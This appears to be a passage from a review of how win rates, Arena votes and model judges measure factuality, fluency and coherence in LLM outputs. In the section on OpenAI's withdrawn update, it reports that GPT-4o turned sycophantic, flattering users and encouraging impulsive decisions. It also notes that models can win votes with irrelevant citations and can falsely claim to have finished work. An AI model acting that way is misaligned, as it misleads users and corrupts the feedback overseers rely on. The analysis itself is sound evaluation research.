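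In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues learned the vectors from 500 high-scoring and 500 low-scoring HelpSteer answers for each of the five attributes. They compared MAT-Steer with nine other ways of adapting Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored every answer on the same attributes, and MAT-Steer won a comparison if its average score was higher than the other method's.

| Other method | MAT-Steer's win rate |
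|---|---|
| LITO (steering) | 55.8% |
| NL-ITI (steering) | 57.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% |
| DPO | 62.9% |
| ICV (steering) | 64.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 67.6% |
| Separately trained add-ons, chosen as needed | 69.2% |
| ITI (steering) | 71.6% |
| Separately trained add-ons, merged | 74.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues take these results as evidence that MAT-Steer improves qualities such as factual correctness and helpfulness while keeping answers fluent and coherent. The win rates do not support such specific conclusions, because correctness makes up only a fifth of the average score that decides each win. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 3 for complexity and 3 for verbosity, and another scores 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. The first answer wins by an average of 3.0 to 2.8, although the second is much more correct. Nguyen and colleagues also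 treated high scores as desirable on all five attributes, including complexity and verbosity, which do not measure quality. MAT-Steer could therefore have gained some of its wins by making answers wordier or more technical.

A win rate of 55.8% over LITO means about 126 wins for every 100 losses. It would take around 280 independent comparisons for the 95% interval to exclude 50%, and FLAME's 51.2% would need more than 6,600. Even a well-established lead of this size doesn't show how much better the answers are, because a difference of 0.2 in the average score counts as a win, just as a difference of 2 would. The result supports only the claim that, on prompts like these, GPT-4o's combined scores favour MAT-Steer somewhat more often than LITO.

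Nguyen and colleagues have more direct evidence for truthfulness. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, steering raised the model's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9%, compared with 58.6% for LITO. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat this experiment but could not fully recreate the data split or adapt the code. In their version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 63.0% without any steering. Nguyen and colleagues used the base Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks the usual assistant training, and this may account for much of the difference. The 12-point gain could still be real, but it only raised a weak baseline to about the level of a model that many developers would have used to begin with.

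## What votes by real users show

In the MAT-Steer comparisons, a model judge scored answers on five fixed attributes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) instead ask their own questions and choose an answer for any reason they like, and nobody checks whether it is true. Their votes are the most direct evidence of what users prefer, but it is less clear how much accuracy affects that preference.

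### How Arena collects votes

A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of the answers, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Voters judge answers to their own questions, which helps them assess helpfulness because nobody else knows exactly what the question was for. It helps less in judging facts, because people often ask about things they do not know. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the public's votes and those of expert raters, but experts who only read the answers may also miss factual errors.

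Voters can mark both answers as bad, which records that neither was good enough. A win rate leaves this out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. In 14 pairs that voters often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and changes in the prompts or the website did not account for the rise. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair still won the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so voters' relative judgments held steady.

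Across the whole site, Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have a win rate of 78% against an average one from May 2023. But voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). They may have come to want more from an answer or noticed more of its flaws, including false statements, but the votes don't show which.

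Some newer votes don't record when a user rejects both answers. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes have counted towards the rankings since May, and Arena discards the vote if the user skips the choice. Every remaining vote therefore has a winner, even if the user thought both answers were poor.

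### Correcting for style

In August 2024 Arena introduced a correction for answer length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(ξA − ξB) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists]

As before, ξ is a model's strength. Each style term is the difference between the two answers' values on a style feature, divided by the sum of those values. For length, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20 / 60, or 0.33. Arena then rescales the terms so that the four effects are comparable. The regression estimates the strengths and the γ coefficients together from all the votes, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

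The correction changed some models' rankings substantially. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama came third. Length had by far the largest effect.

Arena's correction uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate one for each. Like AlpacaEval's, Arena's correction cannot separate padding from useful detail, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

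They describe the correction as separating style from substance, but it removes only the part of a model's appeal that the four measures capture. In 2025 Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Gemini model classified on a scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose, so the scores after the first correction had still partly reflected cheerfulness. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These figures are also observational, and friendlier answers may have been better in other ways.

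In late 2026, the method is still a Bradley–Terry model with added terms. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, fits both plain and style-corrected rankings and gives more weight to models with fewer comparisons. For votes from single-model chats, Arena also corrects for a preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier replies. None of the added terms measures whether an answer is true. Next to each rank, Arena shows the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

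### Citations in Search Arena

The best field evidence on factuality comes from a section of the site for models that search the web. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025. Citations are useful to study because they are meant to let readers check claims. A voter who cares about accuracy and looks at the sources should reward citations that support the text and penalise those that do not.

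The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, much as Arena does for style. To examine the citations, they took about 800 conversations, had a language model split the answers into claims, and checked whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The last column of the table gives the chance that an answer with one standard deviation more of a feature beats an otherwise equal one, assuming that one unit of each feature is one standard deviation, as is usual.

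| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage in user votes as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may be responding to the mere presence of citations. This is plausible because readers have to open the cited page to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Some mismatches were also subtle, with the model's claim being an inference that differed slightly from the source.

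The result is a correlation, and answers with more citations may also contain more useful information. The study measured whether voters reward good sourcing, not whether they reward truth, since an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false. But it does show that a model could gain votes by adding references that don't support its claims. By contrast, GPT-4o mini, the model judge in Feuer and colleagues' experiment, marked answers down when the researchers added references.

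Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media also did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news. A voter may reasonably prefer a blog post about last night's match to an encyclopedia article about the team.

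Another part of the study also suggests that votes reflect factual quality. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so they could not sway voters. Over 544 comparisons, the two versions performed about equally, and the one with search had a win rate of 48.8%, counting each tie as half a win. But voters preferred the version with search on simple factual questions (p = 0.012). In Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search had a win rate of 55.7% against Gemini without it, and the difference was again clearest on factual questions.

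The ordinary Arena showed no citations, so voters must have been responding to something in the text. Answers based on a search usually contained more precise figures, dates and names. These details may have been more accurate, or voters may have simply liked precision, though a model can also produce precise details that are false. Miroyan and colleagues say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

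### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for "an experimental chat version" of one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version that people could download. After users raised questions, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

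In votes that the site released in July 2025, this version still ranked ninth in a plain Bradley–Terry fit, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was also one of the models that fell when Arena corrected for emojis and tone. A developer can evidently tailor a model to voters' tastes, and the resulting score then applies only to that model. Nobody published a comparison of the two versions' factual errors, so we cannot tell from this episode whether the customisation made answers less accurate.

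### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 versions that Meta had tested on the site before the release without revealing their names. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, one of Meta's competitors on the leaderboard. Developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper argues that this inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good, because some will get more favorable votes by chance.

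To test this, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 52.4%. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the two confidence intervals overlap. This is correct but does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that noise.

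The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated advantage of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for identical versions gives a figure closer to Arena's. If 27 identical versions are tested, the highest score should be about two standard errors above the true value. With the margin of error in Cohere's test, that is about 20 points, or a win rate of 53% against an equally good model. This advantage would shrink as votes accumulated.

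New votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes. If the versions really differ, the one voters like best will keep its lead however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. But if voters reward irrelevant citations and a cheerful tone, the model they rank highest may be the one with the most of both.

Developers receive many of the prompts that their models answer on the site, and can train on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena objected that the paper had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% of comparisons by Arena's count, not 8.8%. The dispute is mostly about definitions. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public parameters but unpublished training data or code, a total of 38.6%.

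In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. The result is similar to Feuer and colleagues' finding that preference training can raise an Arena-Hard win rate without adding knowledge.

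Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy since April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A developer who publishes an early score must confirm in writing that the same model will be released, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several versions and withdraw them without publishing the scores, a practice *The Leaderboard Illusion* had asked Arena to forbid.

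### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Optimising for approval can also cause problems when no leaderboard is involved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

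OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of each change.

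Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By the third day of the rollout, the company could see from wider use that trusting them had been a mistake.

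OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is angry with a friend may prefer an answer that takes the user's side, and learn only later that the advice was bad. The case shows that real users' comparisons can favour a change that the developer soon considers harmful. Wen and colleagues had found something similar in controlled experiments, where training raised approval but not correctness. OpenAI did not report win rates or count false statements, so its case does not show how much accuracy suffered.

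### First impressions and later outcomes

Most Arena votes show what users like on first reading, including whether an answer seems to address their question, but not whether its statements proved true. For example, a cook at 2,000 metres who asks about boiling an egg would vote on the two answers before boiling it. If the cook already knows that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, the vote may reflect which answer is true. Otherwise it reflects which answer sounds better informed. A user who runs code from an answer before voting is an exception.

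Pairwise choices can differ from what people reward elsewhere, even when they are used only to measure what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then asked language models to write answers that would attract a given level of engagement. When the target was higher, the models added more claims, evidence and explicit reasoning. On the real platforms, popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and answers with more explicit reasoning were slightly less popular.

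Yet when 100 annotators compared the models' answers with real ones, the models' answers won 60.4% of the 134 comparisons (95% interval 52.0–68.3%), although annotators judged them less human-like in 93.3%. People can therefore prefer an answer they recognise as artificial, even when its style attracts fewer votes on the platforms. The annotators had not asked the questions themselves, and judging both preference and human-likeness for each pair may have influenced their choices. Platform votes are not a better test of truth, since a funny or moving answer can attract votes even if it is wrong.

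Model judges predicted real users' votes poorly. Zhang and colleagues gave four model judges sets of four real answers with different levels of popularity. The best judge, Claude, identified the most popular answer 16% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. A model judge that agrees with people's side-by-side choices may therefore fail to predict how the public responds to the same kind of text elsewhere.

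Arena has begun to record what users do after they receive an answer. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or correct a mistake. Another leaderboard, launched in October, counts failures such as false attribution and claims to have finished work that the model has not done. These signals are closer to the outcome of a task than a vote cast on first reading. But a user who believes a false statement has no reason to correct it and may still download the file.

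## Whether win rates capture fluency and coherence

Win rates can capture fluency and coherence only if the answers differ in these qualities and the judge notices. Voters on Arena can usually tell whether an answer reads well, even though they often cannot tell whether it is true. A judge needs no outside source to notice a clumsy sentence or a contradiction, so win rates might capture fluency and coherence better than factuality. However, current models' short answers in English rarely differ in these qualities. Answers in less widely spoken languages often do, but many model judges are poor at noticing the differences.

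### When both answers are fluent

Suppose a share b of the baseline's answers and a share m of the model's answers contain clumsy language. If one answer is clumsy and the other fluent, the judge picks the fluent one with probability p. If all other comparisons split evenly, then

win rate = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (b − m)

The table applies this to four invented cases.

| Case | Clumsy answers, baseline | Clumsy answers, model | Judge picks the fluent answer | Win rate |
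|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models nearly always fluent | 4% | 2% | 100% | 51% |
| Fluency varies, judge always notices | 60% | 10% | 100% | 75% |
| Fluency varies, judge seldom notices | 60% | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| Fluency varies, judge cannot tell | 60% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the model writes half as many clumsy answers as the baseline, but its win rate rises only from 50% to 51%. A researcher would need about 9,600 comparisons to distinguish the two rates, and a slight difference in content or formatting would outweigh the gain.

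English answers vary little in fluency. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found bad grammar in under 1% of answers, HelpSteer2's coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, and only 1.5% of the HelpSteer2 annotators' reasons mentioned grammar. A model with a 57% win rate on English prompts could therefore be slightly less fluent than the baseline. Judges can still react strongly when fluency varies, as GPT-4 did to the ungrammatical answers in Wu and Aji's experiment.

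### Languages in which fluency still varies

In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers rated answers from GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 in 47 language varieties. Fluency, which here includes coherence and clarity, averaged 4.01 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.11, so many answers fell well short of an expert native speaker's writing.

Model judges often missed these differences. Eight judges with no training on the task scored pairs of answers for fluency, tone, local tone or local factuality. Their scores implied the same result as the human ratings (a win, a loss or a tie) in only 50–59% of pairs. When they scored each answer alone, agreement was 37–45%. Whitehouse and colleagues also used a specially trained judge to improve a small model's answers. Both people and model judges saw an improvement, but the model judges' estimate was 0.6 points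 higher than people's.

### The Norwegian study

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) measured fluency separately from other qualities. They wanted to train an assistant that writes natural Norwegian, but no suitable collection of Norwegian example answers existed. Developers who lack such examples usually machine-translate English ones. A model that imitates the translations picks up translationese, language that follows the original too closely, such as "gjøre en forskjell", a word-for-word rendering of "make a difference".

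The researchers compared three models, all descended from Mistral Nemo 12B:

- **On-policy training:** A version with further training on Norwegian text learned the chat format from 1,000 English conversations. It then improved through reinforcement learning on answers it had written itself, which is what "on-policy" means.
- **Training on translated text:** The same Norwegian version imitated machine-translated answers instead.
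- **Mistral Nemo:** This is the official multilingual assistant, which also served as the judge during the on-policy training.

Five native speakers, all students of computer science or language technology, compared the models' answers to 100 prompts. Each judged all 300 pairs, which took 15–20 hours. They had instructions to ignore accuracy, completeness, creativity and length, and to look for grammatical mistakes, awkward wording and phrases that sounded translated. They could call two answers equally fluent. The answer that more annotators preferred won the comparison, and a tie counted as half a win.

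| Model | Average win rate | Against Mistral Nemo | Against the other Norwegian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 79.7% | 91.8% | 67.5% |
| Training on translated text | 60.0% | 87.5% | 32.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 10.3% | – | – |

The averages depend on which models took part, and having Mistral Nemo as an opponent raised them for both Norwegian models. The 67.5% win rate in the direct comparison is a better measure of what on-policy training adds. About a third of those pairs were ties, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the lead is well established even with 100 prompts. A win rate can evidently measure fluency when judges can perceive it and are told to consider nothing else. Even then the judgments are partly subjective, as individual annotators agreed with the group's choice 83.2% of the time when there was a winner.

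### How a model became more fluent than its judge

During on-policy training, the model generated eight answers to each prompt. Mistral Nemo scored them on qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, using an English reference answer, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mistral Nemo had to be able to distinguish good Norwegian answers from bad ones, but the model was never trained to imitate Mistral Nemo's writing. All eight answers came from a model already trained on Norwegian texts, so the high-scoring ones were probably fluent. By contrast, the model trained on translations had to reproduce a translation program's sentences.

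Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. They measured fluency with an automatic scorer trained on corrected essays by language learners and on sentences translated into English and back. They also measured each judge's overall win rate at rewriting and summarising in Norwegian, using Llama 3.3 70B to compare the judge's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Judge's own fluency (0–100) | Fluency of the model it trained | Judge's overall win rate |
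|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 | 70.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 | 20.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 | 59.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 | 43.5% |

The judges' fluency had almost no correlation with that of the models they trained (0.067). The trained models differed so little in fluency that a correlation could not have shown much, but the scores are convincing, since even the least fluent judge, at 39.0, produced a model that scored 93.1. The researchers built the scorer on the same Norwegian model that they trained, so it may favour that model's way of writing. However, it agreed with the annotators on 85.5% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

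The last column shows that an overall win rate can reflect fluency poorly, even when fluency varies widely. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest win rate and one of the lowest fluency scores, while Mixtral had the lowest win rate and the third-highest fluency score. The correlation between the two measures across the eight models is −0.04, though with so few models, the true relationship could still be fairly strong in either direction. Still, a developer who chose the model with the highest win rate would have picked one that writes unnatural Norwegian. Llama 3.3 70B may have failed to detect the unnatural phrasing or may have given more weight to content, and the win rates can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

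### Judges across languages

A judge's verdicts can change with the language even when the content stays the same. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used the 419 answer pairs of LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to keep every mistake. Translation flipped 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts of four judges, all of which were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, counting ties as half correct.

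Some of these flips may have little to do with language, because swapping the order of the two answers changed about as many verdicts. The translations may also have altered the quality of some answers, although 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still flipped when Yin excluded 19 suspicious items. When the judges compared a good English answer with its own Chinese translation, they declared a tie 82–98% of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not simply favour English.

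*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a wider gap between languages. When both answers were in the same language, judges performed best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in African ones such as Swahili and Yoruba. They did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, even though training data contains more Chinese and Japanese text. Similarity to English may therefore matter as well as the amount of text.

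*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with native speakers about equally well in English, Korean and Chinese, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.66. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they chose the same answer 88–93% of the time. Each language had only one annotator, who made about 100 comparisons, and the question was which answer was more helpful. A judge can pick the more helpful Korean answer without being able to tell natural Korean from stilted Korean.

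Studies of smaller languages suggest that fluency and coherence are harder to judge in them. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian annotators rated 84% of model-written dialogues coherent but gave fluency an average of only 2.1 out of 3. They described the wording as too formal, translated from English, or typical of a good learner. Model judges' coherence rankings also changed unpredictably between Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. However, the human ratings are an uncertain standard because the annotators agreed with one another only moderately (kappas of 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency).

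In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) tested model judges on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 with native speakers' ratings for grammar and coherence. For language correctness, the correlation was 0.16, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that native speakers are still necessary. An overall win rate from such a judge would be an even less direct measure of how good the Bashkir is.

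### Asking a judge about fluency alone

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) used fluency-only win rates in English in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They studied the polished, regular style that models acquire in post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant. An AI-writing detector flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. The researchers then removed one component of the assistants' internal activity, which made most of the assistants much harder to detect, and checked whether the altered models still wrote well.

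Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared texts from the base, assistant and altered models for 50 openings of essays, stories, news articles and similar texts. It judged each pair in both orders, with separate instructions for fluency and relevance. For fluency, it had to ignore relevance, truth, helpfulness, length, style and whether a text sounded human, and declare a tie if both texts read equally well. A text can therefore count as fully fluent and still be recognisably written by AI.

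| Comparison | Win rate, fluency | Win rate, relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant against base model | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Altered assistant against base model | 66.3% | 95.4% |

In the second row, the altered assistants were far more relevant than the base models but only somewhat more fluent. A judge who simply chose the better text would probably have preferred the altered assistants in most cases because they did what the prompt asked. Readers might then have taken the high overall win rate as evidence of good writing.

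The separate win rates also have weaknesses. The 66.3% is based on 50 prompts, so its margin of error is up to 13 points. The judge's definition of fluency also includes coherence, so the figure does not separate awkward sentences from muddled ones. One of the researchers scored 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which text, and these scores matched the judge's on the direction of every difference. But the assistants' advantage in fluency over the base models was 0.86 points on a five-point scale in the researcher's scores and 1.69 in the judge's. The researcher's scores also showed no average difference in relevance between the original and altered assistants, while the judge's showed a difference of 0.74 points. A model judge with careful instructions may therefore rank texts correctly and still exaggerate the differences.

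### Perplexity as a proxy for coherence

Some researchers avoid judges altogether and measure how predictable a text is. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of the text, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = e^(−average natural logarithm of the probabilities)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Muddled text should be harder to predict, so a lower perplexity is supposed to indicate better coherence. There is some evidence for this. In 98.5% of cases, Reddit texts had a lower perplexity under Llama 2 13B in their original form than with their sentences shuffled.

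Wang and colleagues used this measure in 2023 to evaluate a model they had trained on HelpSteer with a method called SteerLM. In SteerLM, a model learns from answers labelled with attribute scores, and users then request the scores they want. Twelve volunteers also ranked three models' answers to 80 MT-Bench prompts by helpfulness.

| Model | Perplexity | Average length in characters | Human win rate against SteerLM |
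|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 2.9 | 1,193 | – |
| RLHF on public data | 3.4 | 832 | 37.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 1,351 | 42.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.2 | 604 | Not compared |

SteerLM had both the lowest perplexity and the highest win rates, but the two measures do not otherwise match. The RLHF model had a lower perplexity than Llama 2 Chat but did slightly worse against SteerLM. When the RLHF model and Llama 2 Chat were compared directly, they were almost level (50.8% to 49.2%). The volunteers ranked answers by helpfulness, so their choices did not directly test coherence.

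A further experiment casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of coherence. When Wang and colleagues left the coherence ratings out of SteerLM's training, perplexity rose only from 2.88 to 2.97. Leaving out the verbosity ratings raised it to 3.72 and made the answers shorter. Shorter texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context for predicting each word. Repetition lowers perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict, yet HelpSteer's guidelines count repetition as a fault in coherence.

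The result also depends on which model measures perplexity. Wang and colleagues first tried GPT-2 medium, an older and smaller model, which gave many of the answers a perplexity above 100. Perplexities from different models are hard to compare even if the models are equally good, because the models divide words into different numbers of tokens. If two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 64, the one that splits it into two tokens has a perplexity of 8, and the one that splits it into six has a perplexity of 2. Arabov and Khaybullina found that the average number of tokens per word in Bashkir ranged from 2.9 to 7.8, and they warn against comparing models by perplexity for this reason.

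### Coherence scores in steering experiments

Steering a model too strongly can turn its text into gibberish, so researchers who steer models have a reason to measure coherence. *ORBIT* therefore used GPT-4o mini to score each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and also to rate how strongly the answer showed the intended traits, such as humour or empathy. The table compares ORBIT, which mainly rotates the model's internal activity, with a simpler method that adds a vector for each trait. Both methods have a default strength of 1.

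| Strength of the added push | Simple addition: trait score (0–10) | Simple addition: coherence | ORBIT: trait score (0–10) | ORBIT: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 92.9 | 2.4 | 86.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 90.1 | 3.0 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 45.8 | 3.5 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 30.5 |

Trait scores alone would favour ORBIT at strength 2 or 4, where much of the text is confused. In another test, simple addition reached its highest trait score, 6.1, when its text was largely unintelligible. If a judge compared such answers only for humour or empathy, a model could win many comparisons with confused or unintelligible text.

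The coherence score is more useful for detecting that a model's writing has broken down than for measuring small differences in quality. Unsteered models nearly always scored between 90 and 94, which leaves little room to distinguish good writers. The judge's definition of coherence combines grammar, consistency and whether the answer responds to the question, so a drop does not show which of these got worse. The researchers set the competing methods in their main comparison to the strongest steering that remained coherent, which partly explains those methods' high scores. A second judge, from another company, produced similar coherence scores (a correlation of 0.86).

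*ORBIT* also directly tests MAT-Steer, whose developers had used win rates on combined attributes to argue that it keeps answers coherent. GPT-4o scored answers to 500 prompts by HelpSteer's definitions. With MAT-Steer, average coherence fell from 3.68 to 3.46 out of 4, and helpfulness fell from 3.47 to 3.23. This shows why a claim about coherence needs a coherence score, but it does not refute the earlier win rates, because ORBIT's developers were testing a competitor's method, used a different model and included conciseness as one of the goals.

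### Coherence across long answers

Human ratings of coherence are older than either of these measures. Stiennon and colleagues collected them in 2020, but only for short summaries. Texts that short have little room for contradictions, and so do most replies to benchmark prompts.

Long texts are harder to keep consistent. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined stories that can run to tens of thousands of words and found that models contradict their own facts, characterization and rules for the fictional world. The researchers built a checker that looks for contradictions and cites passages from the story as evidence for each one. Most errors concerned facts and time, and errors tended to occur around the middle of a story and in passages where the model had been less certain which word to write next.

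*ConWriter* (2026), which presents a method for preventing inconsistencies in long stories, reports that strong commercial models still produce them. Some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. This rate can be misleading, because readers of a longer story may encounter more errors even when the rate is lower. For example, a 3,000-word story with two contradictions has 0.67 per thousand words, while a 12,000-word story with six has 0.5.

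Current models may therefore still differ in coherence, but a win rate on short prompts is unlikely to reveal the difference. Longer prompts would help only if the judge noticed the contradictions. A judge might have to remember on page 30 of a story that a character had died on page 12, and keep track of similar details in the other model's story before choosing between them. A judge who missed the contradiction could prefer the inconsistent story for its plot or prose, since every sentence in it may be fluent.
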